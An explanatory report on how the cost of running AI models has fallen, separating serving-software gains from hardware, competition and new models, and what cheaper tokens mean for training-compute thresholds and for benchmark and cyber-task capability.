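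Hardware sets the final limit on speed, and how close a system gets to it depends on the job. The H200 was close to its limit in the InferenceX test, but there is much more room for improvement when serving a single user who wants the fastest possible answer. GLM-5 has to read about 42 gigabytes of eight-bit weights for each token, and eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes a second, which would allow about 1,500 tokens a second without speculative decoding. TileRT's best result was 494, about a third of that. Most of the gap comes from delays in starting and coordinating work on the chip. Better software can shorten those delays, but as SemiAnalysis points out, it can't increase memory bandwidth, which takes a new chip.

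A new chip raises the performance limit, but its software isn't fully tuned at release. An operator who keeps buying the latest chips will therefore see large software gains with each generation, even if those gains level off within a year. Part of each gain should be credited to the chip, because the tuning uses capacity that older hardware lacked.

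## How fast has the price of a fixed level of performance fallen, and how much of that needed no training?

Estimates of the yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI performance range from less than twofold to 900-fold. Most of the measured fall came from new models, which need training runs of their own. Nobody has measured how much of the fall across the whole market came from running existing models more efficiently. The list prices of existing models have barely moved, but that is weak evidence about costs, because a developer who learns to serve a model more cheaply can keep the savings.

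### Why the estimates differ so much

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53 per cent on the same test and cost $0.12. The lowest price for at least GPT-4's score had fallen about 310-fold in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI, which collected these prices, estimates a fall of 40-fold a year because it fits a trend line through all six record-low prices, and that line starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's.

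Epoch AI repeated this for six benchmarks, with several target scores on each, and found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The slowest falls are for scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already reached in 2023. The fastest is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and is based on only four models over seven months. The trend line fell 53-fold in that time, equivalent to roughly 900-fold a year. Phi 4 alone accounts for the last step, from $2.19 to $0.12. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are the most recent and may not persist. The median trend across all 21 target scores is a fall of a little under 50-fold a year.

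A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs. If a new model costs a fifth as much per token but uses ten times as many, the job costs twice as much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They give two other reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch AI's. Their period leaves out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they used almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

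The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of a fixed capability drops quickly. A summary of that article, gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), gives an example from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens at high reasoning effort to score about 27 per cent. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score at low effort with 5 million. The two models have different prices per token, so the cost didn't necessarily fall by the same factor. The saving came from a new model that needed less reasoning, and an operator couldn't have got it by serving o4-mini more efficiently.

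Epoch AI published a second estimate in September 2026, when Roodman and Bye wrote that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the underlying work extends the earlier method to the cost of completing tasks and compares models at different reasoning settings and token budgets.

Two other studies use the methods of official price statistics and find much slower falls. Both build a hedonic index, which relates the prices of all the models on sale to their quality and estimates how much the price of a given quality changes from one period to the next. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used list prices and weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. Holding capability, speed and some other features constant, they found that prices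 fell 71 per cent a year, or about 3.4-fold. Zhu used list prices for a larger set of models and a different measure of capability, and found that prices fell about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold.

| Estimate | Period | What is priced | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first estimate | November 2021 to February 2025 | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | 9 to 900 times |
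| Epoch AI, second estimate | Since 2023 | Completing a task | About 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Running a whole benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | A token, with capability and other features held constant | 3.4 times |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token, with capability held constant | 1.7 times (1.4 to 2.4 with other methods) |

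The higher estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a target, while an index covers every model on sale, including those that offer poor value. That difference explains only part of the gap. When Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level. The choice of period seems to matter more. Zhu's index fell only in 2025, and it rose by about 5 per cent between January and July 2026, although the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a fall.

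Zhu's result also depends on which benchmarks make up the capability scale. Six of the nine older benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the main estimate from 1.7 to 1.4 times a year, and the margin of error for the lower estimate includes no fall at all. If newer models score well partly because they have seen the questions, any index or trend that relies on those scores overstates how fast the price of real ability is falling.

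Zhu couldn't establish that the cost per task had fallen. This doesn't refute Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, because Zhu's token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

Comparisons of list prices are simpler but don't hold performance constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates a 600-fold fall from GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens in June 2020, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year, but Gemini 2.0 Flash is far better than GPT-3, so this rate understates how fast the price of GPT-3's level of performance fell.

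### Existing models rarely get cheaper

The most relevant price for serving efficiency is that of a single model over time. Economists track such prices with a matched-model index, which compares each product only with itself. In Zhu's data, this index fell by 7 per cent a year. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it fell by 14 per cent a year with all models weighted equally, but rose by about 11 per cent with models weighted by use.

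The rise came from two popular models whose developers launched them at promotional prices and charged more once customers had adopted them. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. In a typical week, developers on OpenRouter changed the prices of only about 3.5 per cent of their models.

New models therefore account for nearly all of the fall in these two studies. Zhu found that half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. In the three months with the largest falls, models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.2 per cent. Epoch AI's list of record-low prices has the same pattern. Only two records came from a price cut to the model that already held the record, and every other record went to a new model or a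 new version. The two cuts were to GPT-3, which went from $60 to $20 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022, and Llama 2 7B, which went from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024.

Serving gains may be larger than these figures suggest. Developers choose their list prices, and can leave them unchanged while the cost of serving falls by half. Zhu's prices also exclude discounts for large customers, work that can wait and text already in a cache. A developer who expects serving costs to fall may set a low price at launch, so the later gain appears in the data as part of the new model's price.

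Prices of open-weight models could show more, because many companies host the same weights and compete on price. Gundlach and colleagues recorded a new data point whenever a model's lowest price changed, which gave them 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond. But they didn't publish a separate price trend for unchanged models. They also left out some price rises, which they attribute to cheap hosts dropping old models, so a trend calculated from their data would be biased towards falls.

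### Inside the factor of three

Gundlach and colleagues come closest to separating technical progress from other causes. They estimate that "algorithmic" progress, meaning everything technical except hardware, makes a given level of performance about three times cheaper each year. This estimate includes gains from better models as well as from better serving.

They start with a regression, which finds the best-fitting values of a, b and c in

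log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so going from 90 to 95 per cent counts for nearly four times as much as going from 50 to 55. When time is measured in years, c is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a constant score. For example, a value of −1.67 means cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

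They fitted this only to models on the price-performance frontier, leaving out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. They argue that a customer who wants good value would choose a model on this frontier.

The regression was then repeated for open-weight models alone. A company that sells its own closed model can charge well above cost and lower the price when a rival appears. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. Changes in open-weight prices should therefore reflect technical progress more than changes in profit margins.

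Finally, they divided the open-weight trend by the yearly improvement in hardware. The table gives the yearly fall in cost at each stage, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the frontier | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight models on the frontier | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
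| The same, after allowing for hardware | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |

They also tested SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-engineering problems, but had only 13 data points on the frontier and too few open-weight models for the later steps. They estimate that the price fell by a factor of 4.7 across all frontier models, with an interval from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall in price.

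The hardware step contains a small inconsistency. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year, a factor of 1.3, but treat it as a 30 per cent fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 would leave about 3.5 or 3.6 rather than 3.2 or 3.3, a difference well within the confidence intervals.

The choice of models affects the estimate much more. When the regression covers all open-weight models, including those off the frontier, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year. With the allowance for hardware, the cost rises slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of these models were designed for other goals, such as fast responses. The rate also varies with the level of performance. For all models together, the cost fell by a factor of about 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA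 Diamond scores and 1.7 a year in the lowest.

The assumption that open-weight prices track costs may also be wrong. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues agreed, in reply to a comment on an earlier version of their work, that many hosts set their prices for a service with fast responses. Faster service costs much more per token, so if hosts moved towards faster or slower service over the period, the resulting price change would look like a change in efficiency.

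Even if the factor of three is right, it includes far more than improvements in serving. Gundlach and colleagues write in a footnote to *The Price of Progress* that their definition of algorithmic progress could include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. All three involve training new weights. A small model that matches last year's large one needs less arithmetic and less memory traffic per token, even if the serving software is unchanged.

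Some of these savings require extra training compute. For example, a developer can get a model that is cheap to run by training a small one on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only expense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can reduce inference compute by about a factor of ten. All of that extra training counts toward a training-compute threshold, whereas distillation can add much less. Two models that are equally cheap to run could therefore have very different training counts, depending on which method was used.

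Tadepalli uses the factor of 3.2 in a model of whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips. Because the factor comes from only a few open-weight models over a short period, Tadepalli gives it half weight in an average of four estimates. In the model, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

### An attempt to separate models from serving

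The earlier version by Gundlach and colleagues goes one step further. It divides the fall in price into two parts:

- the number of weights a model uses per token to reach a given score, which falls with distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and longer training;
- the price per token divided by the number of weights, which falls with methods such as speculative decoding and better caching.

One problem with using the second part as a measure of serving efficiency is that Gundlach and colleagues include grouped-query attention in it. This method shrinks the key-value cache by letting parts of the attention mechanism share stored values, and a developer has to build it into the model during training or retrain the model to add it.

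The other problem is that they took nearly all the prices in May 2025 and compared models by release date, so a model from early 2024 and one from spring 2025 both appear at that month's prices. They did this to keep hardware improvements out of the trend, since every host was by then using current chips. But every host was also using current serving software. A new version of vLLM that halved the cost of running both models would lower both prices and leave the trend unchanged. The trend can therefore reflect gains from a serving method only if the method helps newer models more than older ones.

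A better test would follow one set of open-weight models for several years, at a constant response speed, and subtract the effect of new chips. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest market-wide figure comes from Li, who reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of that gain could come from better software, but some could also come from newer systems' faster memory and chip-to-chip links, which arithmetic capacity doesn't measure.

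### Google's 33-fold fall in energy

Energy is a useful check on prices because it doesn't depend on profit margins. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in Google's data centres in May 2025. That was 33 times less than a year earlier, which implies nearly 8 watt-hours in May 2024. The figure includes the AI chips, the ordinary processors that support them, idle machines, and cooling.

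Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to "model improvements" and a factor of 1.4 to better use of machines. Multiplied together, these give about 32, which accounts for the whole fall apart from rounding. They don't define the two categories in detail or explain how they separated them.

Google's paper lists speculative decoding among the likely reasons for the savings, under "optimized inference and serving" with distillation, and notes that it lets Google serve more responses with fewer chips. The paper doesn't measure the effect of speculative decoding or assign it to either factor. But the two factors account for almost the entire fall, so speculative decoding must either belong to one of them or have had very little effect. If "model improvements" means everything that reduces the machine time for a prompt, it includes speculative decoding, and the factor of 23 includes some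 serving gains. If Google counted speculative decoding as better use of machines, its effect was at most 1.4-fold. So the 1.4 isn't a reliable estimate of what serving contributed.

The 33-fold fall also wasn't measured at a fixed level of performance. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model in the app, ranked the models by that average, and took as the median the average of the model that handled the middle prompt. Suppose a large model handles 60 per cent of prompts and a small one handles the rest. The median is then the large model's average. If Google moves another 15 per cent of prompts to the small model, the median drops to the small model's average, even though neither model has become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues don't say how much of the fall came from such changes, but they do mention that Google uses distillation to make smaller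 models for serving, such as Gemini Flash, and that these allow larger batches at the same response speed.

The median prompt is probably also fairly easy. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, some with very high token counts, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. A customer who sends only such prompts might have seen a very different change.

### Sorting the causes

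The table gives the best available range for each cause of the fall in price. The ranges come from different periods and methods, so multiplying them wouldn't reproduce any of the totals.

| Cause | Yearly factor | Evidence | Does it need training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.3 to 1.4 | Trend in chip performance per dollar, used by Gundlach and colleagues | No |
| Competition and pricing | 1.2 to 2.5, but possibly none | All frontier models compared with open-weight ones, from the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues | No |
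| New or retrained models | Not measured separately | The 23-fold energy saving of Elsworth and colleagues is for one product and may include serving | Yes |
| Serving alone | Not measured for the market | List prices of existing models fell 1.07 to 1.16 times a year; tests on the same chips range from no gain to 2.8 times in about six months | No, or very little |
| New models and serving together | About 3.2, with intervals from 1.4 to 7.9 | Open-weight prices after allowing for hardware, from Gundlach and colleagues | Partly |

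The range for competition comes from dividing the first row of the regression results by the second, which is 5.3 divided by 4.6 for science and 11.7 divided by 4.7 for mathematics. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the true effect could be zero. The ratio may also include some serving gains. If closed developers improved their private serving software faster than the companies hosting open-weight models improved theirs, closed developers' prices would have fallen faster for a technical reason, and this method would count the difference as competition.

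The same-chip tests allow a rough estimate of the contribution from serving software alone. Suppose that software doubles or nearly triples a chip's output soon after the chip's release and then adds little, and that operators move to a new generation every two years. Serving software would then multiply output by about 1.4 to 1.7 a year on average, leaving a factor of roughly 1.9 to 2.3 of the combined 3.2 for better models. If operators instead changed chips every year, software would contribute a factor of 2 to 2.8 and account for most of the 3.2. Both estimates probably overstate the effect of software, because the tests that improved this much were among the best results.

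Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given science score fell 5.3-fold a year. On the two-year assumption, improvements in serving would account for a factor of only 1.4 to 1.7 a year, so a regulator who attributed the whole fall to serving would greatly overestimate its effect. The rest would come from better chips, lower margins and new models, though the compute used to train those models is at least counted separately.

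### The best models cost more to run

The best available performance became more expensive even as the price of a fixed level of performance fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day on each of their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The exact rates are uncertain because they are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

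Both trends can hold at once because new records have needed much more inference. If the price per unit of inference falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much inference, that record costs ten times as much as the last one. The best models have become larger, and they reason for longer before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

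They also estimated how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending on inference. Among models on the price-performance frontier, the logit of the GPQA Diamond score rose by 1.30 a year. With the cost of running the benchmark held constant, it rose by only 0.68, so about half of the progress on this test was associated with higher spending. The same adjustment reduced the yearly rise only from 2.6 to 2.2 in mathematics and from 1.1 to 0.89 in software engineering. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved models in mathematics and software engineering without directly raising the cost of running them. These are correlations across models, so they don't show what would happen if a developer spent more on running a particular model.

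A customer who accepts last year's best performance can therefore buy it for a fraction of last year's price, often from a smaller model. Buying the best performance available still costs more each year, even though serving has become more efficient. Independent testers face these rising prices when they evaluate new frontier models. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models already costs thousands of dollars, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such costs burden small academic groups most. They recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark score also publish the price and computing resources required to obtain it.

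## Do cheaper tokens make a deployed model more capable?

Cheaper tokens make a deployed model more capable only if someone uses the saving to buy more of them. With exact speculative decoding, a model that solves 40 per cent of a set of problems still solves 40 per cent when its answers cost a third as much. The user can spend the saving on longer reasoning, repeated attempts at the same problem, or more copies of the model working at once. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can raise scores, but the gain varies greatly between tasks, and further spending eventually adds almost nothing. Extra copies get more work done, even if each copy is no more capable than before.

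### Ord's argument against training thresholds

If a model gives better answers when it uses more computation on a task, a developer can reach a given level of ability with less training and more inference. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, that uses 10,000 times as much inference as usual and performs like a model trained with 10^27. A user who needs better performance on only a few important tasks could use 100,000 times as much inference for those alone. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, that comes to $1,000 a task, which is far too much for a chatbot but could be cheap for a valuable proof or a cyberattack.

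The first version of the essay, which Forethought published in February 2025, treats each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. By that rule, 10,000 times the inference raises the model from the level of 10^24 FLOP to that of about 6 × 10^26, close to the figure in the example. The October version treats ten times the inference as equivalent to three to ten times the pre-training. At the low end, the model would reach only the level of about 10^26 FLOP.

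Ord's conclusion also softened. In February, Ord expected rapid growth of inference at deployment to "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. By October, Ord thought it would "potentially undermine" the thresholds and no longer saw this as a sufficient reason to abandon them. Performance often levels off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models are still likely to be above the threshold.

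Developers keep finding ways to delay the plateau. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But the two models differ partly in their training, and the ability to benefit from long reasoning comes largely from training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably had the same base model and less than 10 per cent more training compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. A measure of training compute would barely reflect that improvement. More efficient serving makes the long reasoning cheaper to use, but it didn't cause the improvement.

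### How much inference replaces how much training

The best-known estimate of how much inference compute can replace training compute predates reasoning models. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated the tradeoff for each technique separately. With repeated sampling, where software generates many answers and filters them, a developer could reduce training compute by one order of magnitude by using 1.5 orders more inference compute, or about 30 times as much. Combining techniques extended the tradeoff to two or three orders. As a rule of thumb across techniques, one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute replace about one of training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats the original warning that techniques and subjects differ too much for a precise general figure.

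Ruiloba Portilla tested the rule on newer models, using scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis and training-compute estimates from Epoch AI. The four main benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a 2025 mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

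Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, for models from every half-year. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but dividing the two token counts gives a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders. Both figures are within the older range of one to two orders.

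Neither result should carry much weight, because both come from one score on one benchmark, and developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute. The groups also contain different models, so the curves don't show what happens when one model gets more tokens. The models that use the most tokens tend to be newer ones that developers trained to reason, so some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens may come from better training.

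Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because models trained with more compute usually have more weights and so use more FLOP per token. If the 10^25 models used three times as many weights per token, 14.4 times as many tokens from the smaller models would take only 4.8 times as many FLOP, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Longer answers also require more compute for attention to earlier text, which would offset some of this saving. Measured in FLOP, replacing training may therefore take less additional inference than the figures of 1.4 and 1.2 suggest.

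Ruiloba Portilla also made a cleaner comparison between two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more.

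The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, which suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on harder tasks. If a small model gains less from extra tokens on a hard task, it needs more of them to catch up with a large one, and may never catch up. Ruiloba Portilla draws the opposite conclusion from this result, that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks.

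The rate also depends on the kind of training. According to Epoch AI, Ord read OpenAI's charts for o1 as showing that 100 times more inference raised its score on competition mathematics from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI is reluctant to conclude much from so few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Reinforcement learning is only part of total training compute, so Ord's comparison doesn't directly contradict the 1.4-to-1 rate.

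### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a user spends a fixed sum on one model and the price of its tokens falls by a factor of r. The user can now buy r times as many. If x orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training, then

training-equivalent gain = r^(1/x)

This gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. An exchange rate measured in tokens is appropriate because the user buys tokens from the same model before and after the price falls.

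| Orders of magnitude of inference per order of training | Tokens 3 times cheaper | Tokens 5 times cheaper | Tokens 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Llama 3 70B was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would need a gain equivalent to 1.6 times the training compute to match a model at the European threshold. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute substitute for one of training compute, tokens would have to be about 1.9 times cheaper. In tests by Abramovich and colleagues, EAGLE-3 cut the cost of Llama 3.3 70B's tokens by almost exactly that factor. In theory, then, a drafter alone could make a model below the threshold as capable as one at it.

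In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because Llama 3 70B isn't a reasoning model and may not make good use of the extra tokens. Before the price fell, a user could also have got the same improvement by spending 1.9 times as much. A lower price lets more people afford a given level of ability, but it doesn't raise the highest level that a user with plenty of money can reach.

The table's figures also hold only if the whole bill falls by the same factor. Speculative decoding makes only token generation cheaper, and agents also spend a lot on processing their own growing history. If generation accounts for half the bill and becomes three times cheaper, the bill falls by a third. The budget then buys 1.5 times as much work, and the training-equivalent gain at 1.4 to 1 is 1.3 instead of 2.2. If the saving comes from quantization instead, some of the extra tokens may only make up for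 lost quality.

### Where extra tokens still raise scores

The exchange rate is an average, and a particular user's gain depends on how much more the model can do with a larger budget. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes a model's ability as a curve of score against spending. If tokens become three times cheaper, the same spending buys the score that used to require three times as much. The improvement can be large where the curve is steep, but it is close to nothing where the curve is flat.

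*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured such curves on seven benchmarks. For five of them, it compared scores at the largest budget evaluators typically use with scores at a bigger one. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

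| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
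| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because the token budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the first 16,000. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points, cutting the price of tokens to a third would add about 5.6 points on FrontierMath for a user who could previously afford a million tokens, and almost nothing on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gain differed widely between models.

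These scores may overstate the benefit of extra spending. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any one was correct. In half the runs, the models also received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 points without it. A user who can't tell which answer is correct would see a smaller gain than either of these.

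Splitting a token budget across several attempts can help where lengthening a single attempt doesn't. With the same total number of tokens, ten shorter attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench and from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. The share rose by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and the three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't include repeated sampling, so their plateaus may understate what a user could get from a larger budget.

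Repeated attempts work best when a computer can check the answers. METR cites results for AlphaCode, a program-writing system that solved almost no problems on its first attempt, more than 15 per cent with 1,000 attempts, and more than 30 per cent with a million. Between 1,000 and a million attempts, each tenfold increase added about 5 percentage points. Without an automatic check, common ways of choosing the best answer stop producing better results after several hundred attempts.

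Large token budgets also help with hacking tasks, because an agent can try an attack and see whether it worked. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks.

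A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures an agent's ability by how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks it can complete. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80 per cent reliability. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours. Twenty times as many tokens therefore let the models complete tasks about seven times as long. If the relationship is smooth between those budgets, tripling the tokens roughly doubles the length.

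AISI had earlier estimated that this measure doubles every 4.7 months as new models come out, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens. A threefold fall in token prices could then help a hacker with a fixed amount to spend as much as nearly five months of progress in models would. But the 14-hour figure is rough, and AISI has also written that its tasks become too easy to measure the limit properly once it removes the 2.5-million-token cap.

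Larger token budgets have helped less in software engineering. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had used until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 42 minutes. Later models may benefit from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off at small budgets, while scores for newer ones generally kept improving. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. Serving efficiency may therefore matter more for the next generation of models than these measurements suggest.

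Long tasks complicate the comparison with training. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an inference bill might grow. The model may use more compute on the same task, or the task may be larger. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. An agent that stops at 2.5 million tokens may have the skill to finish the task but not the token budget. In that case, cheaper tokens make an existing ability affordable, and it is misleading to describe the change as a training-equivalent gain.

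### When the saving makes no difference

Cheaper tokens don't improve the answers if the user could already afford as many as the model could use. In AISI's hacking tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Cutting the cost of that run from $10 to $3 would hardly matter to an attacker with one valuable target.

A model's skill can limit what it achieves even at much larger budgets. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's July 2026 prices for a run of 100 million tokens in a simulated network attack. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but none of the models with listed prices completed the attack. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding each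 time.

Users gain nothing from buying more tokens once the model's performance has plateaued, and those satisfied with its current answers may prefer to save the money. The provider may also keep the savings instead of lowering prices.

Some users are limited by time rather than money. Suppose a model has one minute to respond to a fault in a computer network. If speculative decoding doubles its speed, it can reason for twice as many tokens before the deadline, even if the price per token stays the same. The exchange rate then applies to the gain in speed. At 1.4 to 1, doubling the speed is equivalent to about 1.6 times as much training compute.

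Earlier safety tests therefore remain valid under an exact efficiency method only up to the token budget the testers used. Caparelli Piochi argues that assessments at fixed budgets go out of date because they miss abilities that appear with longer reasoning. Suppose a developer tests a model with 2.5 million tokens per task, and prices later fall until customers routinely use 50 million. Every answer still follows the tested model's distribution, but nobody has tested what the model can do with the larger budget.

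### More copies of the same model

Running more copies has a simpler effect. An essay by Epoch AI on the advantages of training a model once and running it many times uses the formula

output ∝ I × T^c

T is training compute, I is inference compute, and c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and expects this tradeoff to hold over only a few orders of magnitude. Output is the total amount of work, such as lines of code of a given quality, so doubling the number of copies doubles it.

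If serving a model becomes ten times cheaper, the same money pays for ten times as many copies and ten times as much work. At c = 1.4, a developer would need 5.2 times the training compute to get the same increase from training alone. But the formula holds only if the model can do the work and the copies can divide it. A thousand agents that can each handle an hour-long task may not be able to complete a project that takes one person a thousand hours, because someone has to break it into tasks of an hour or less.

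Many harmful activities are easy to split into separate attempts. Suppose a scam conversation costs 10 cents in tokens and one in 5,000 earns $200. The average return is 4 cents, so the scam loses money and nobody runs it. If tokens become three times cheaper, each conversation costs about 3.3 cents and makes a small profit. The number of conversations could go from none to millions, even though the model is no more persuasive. A training-equivalent gain of 2.2 doesn't capture that increase in volume.

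The same applies to a hacking agent that breaks into one network in a hundred. An attacker who can afford to target 100 networks can expect one success, or ten if tokens cost a tenth as much. Trying the same network ten times usually helps much less, because an agent that lacks the necessary skill will fail every time, and each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

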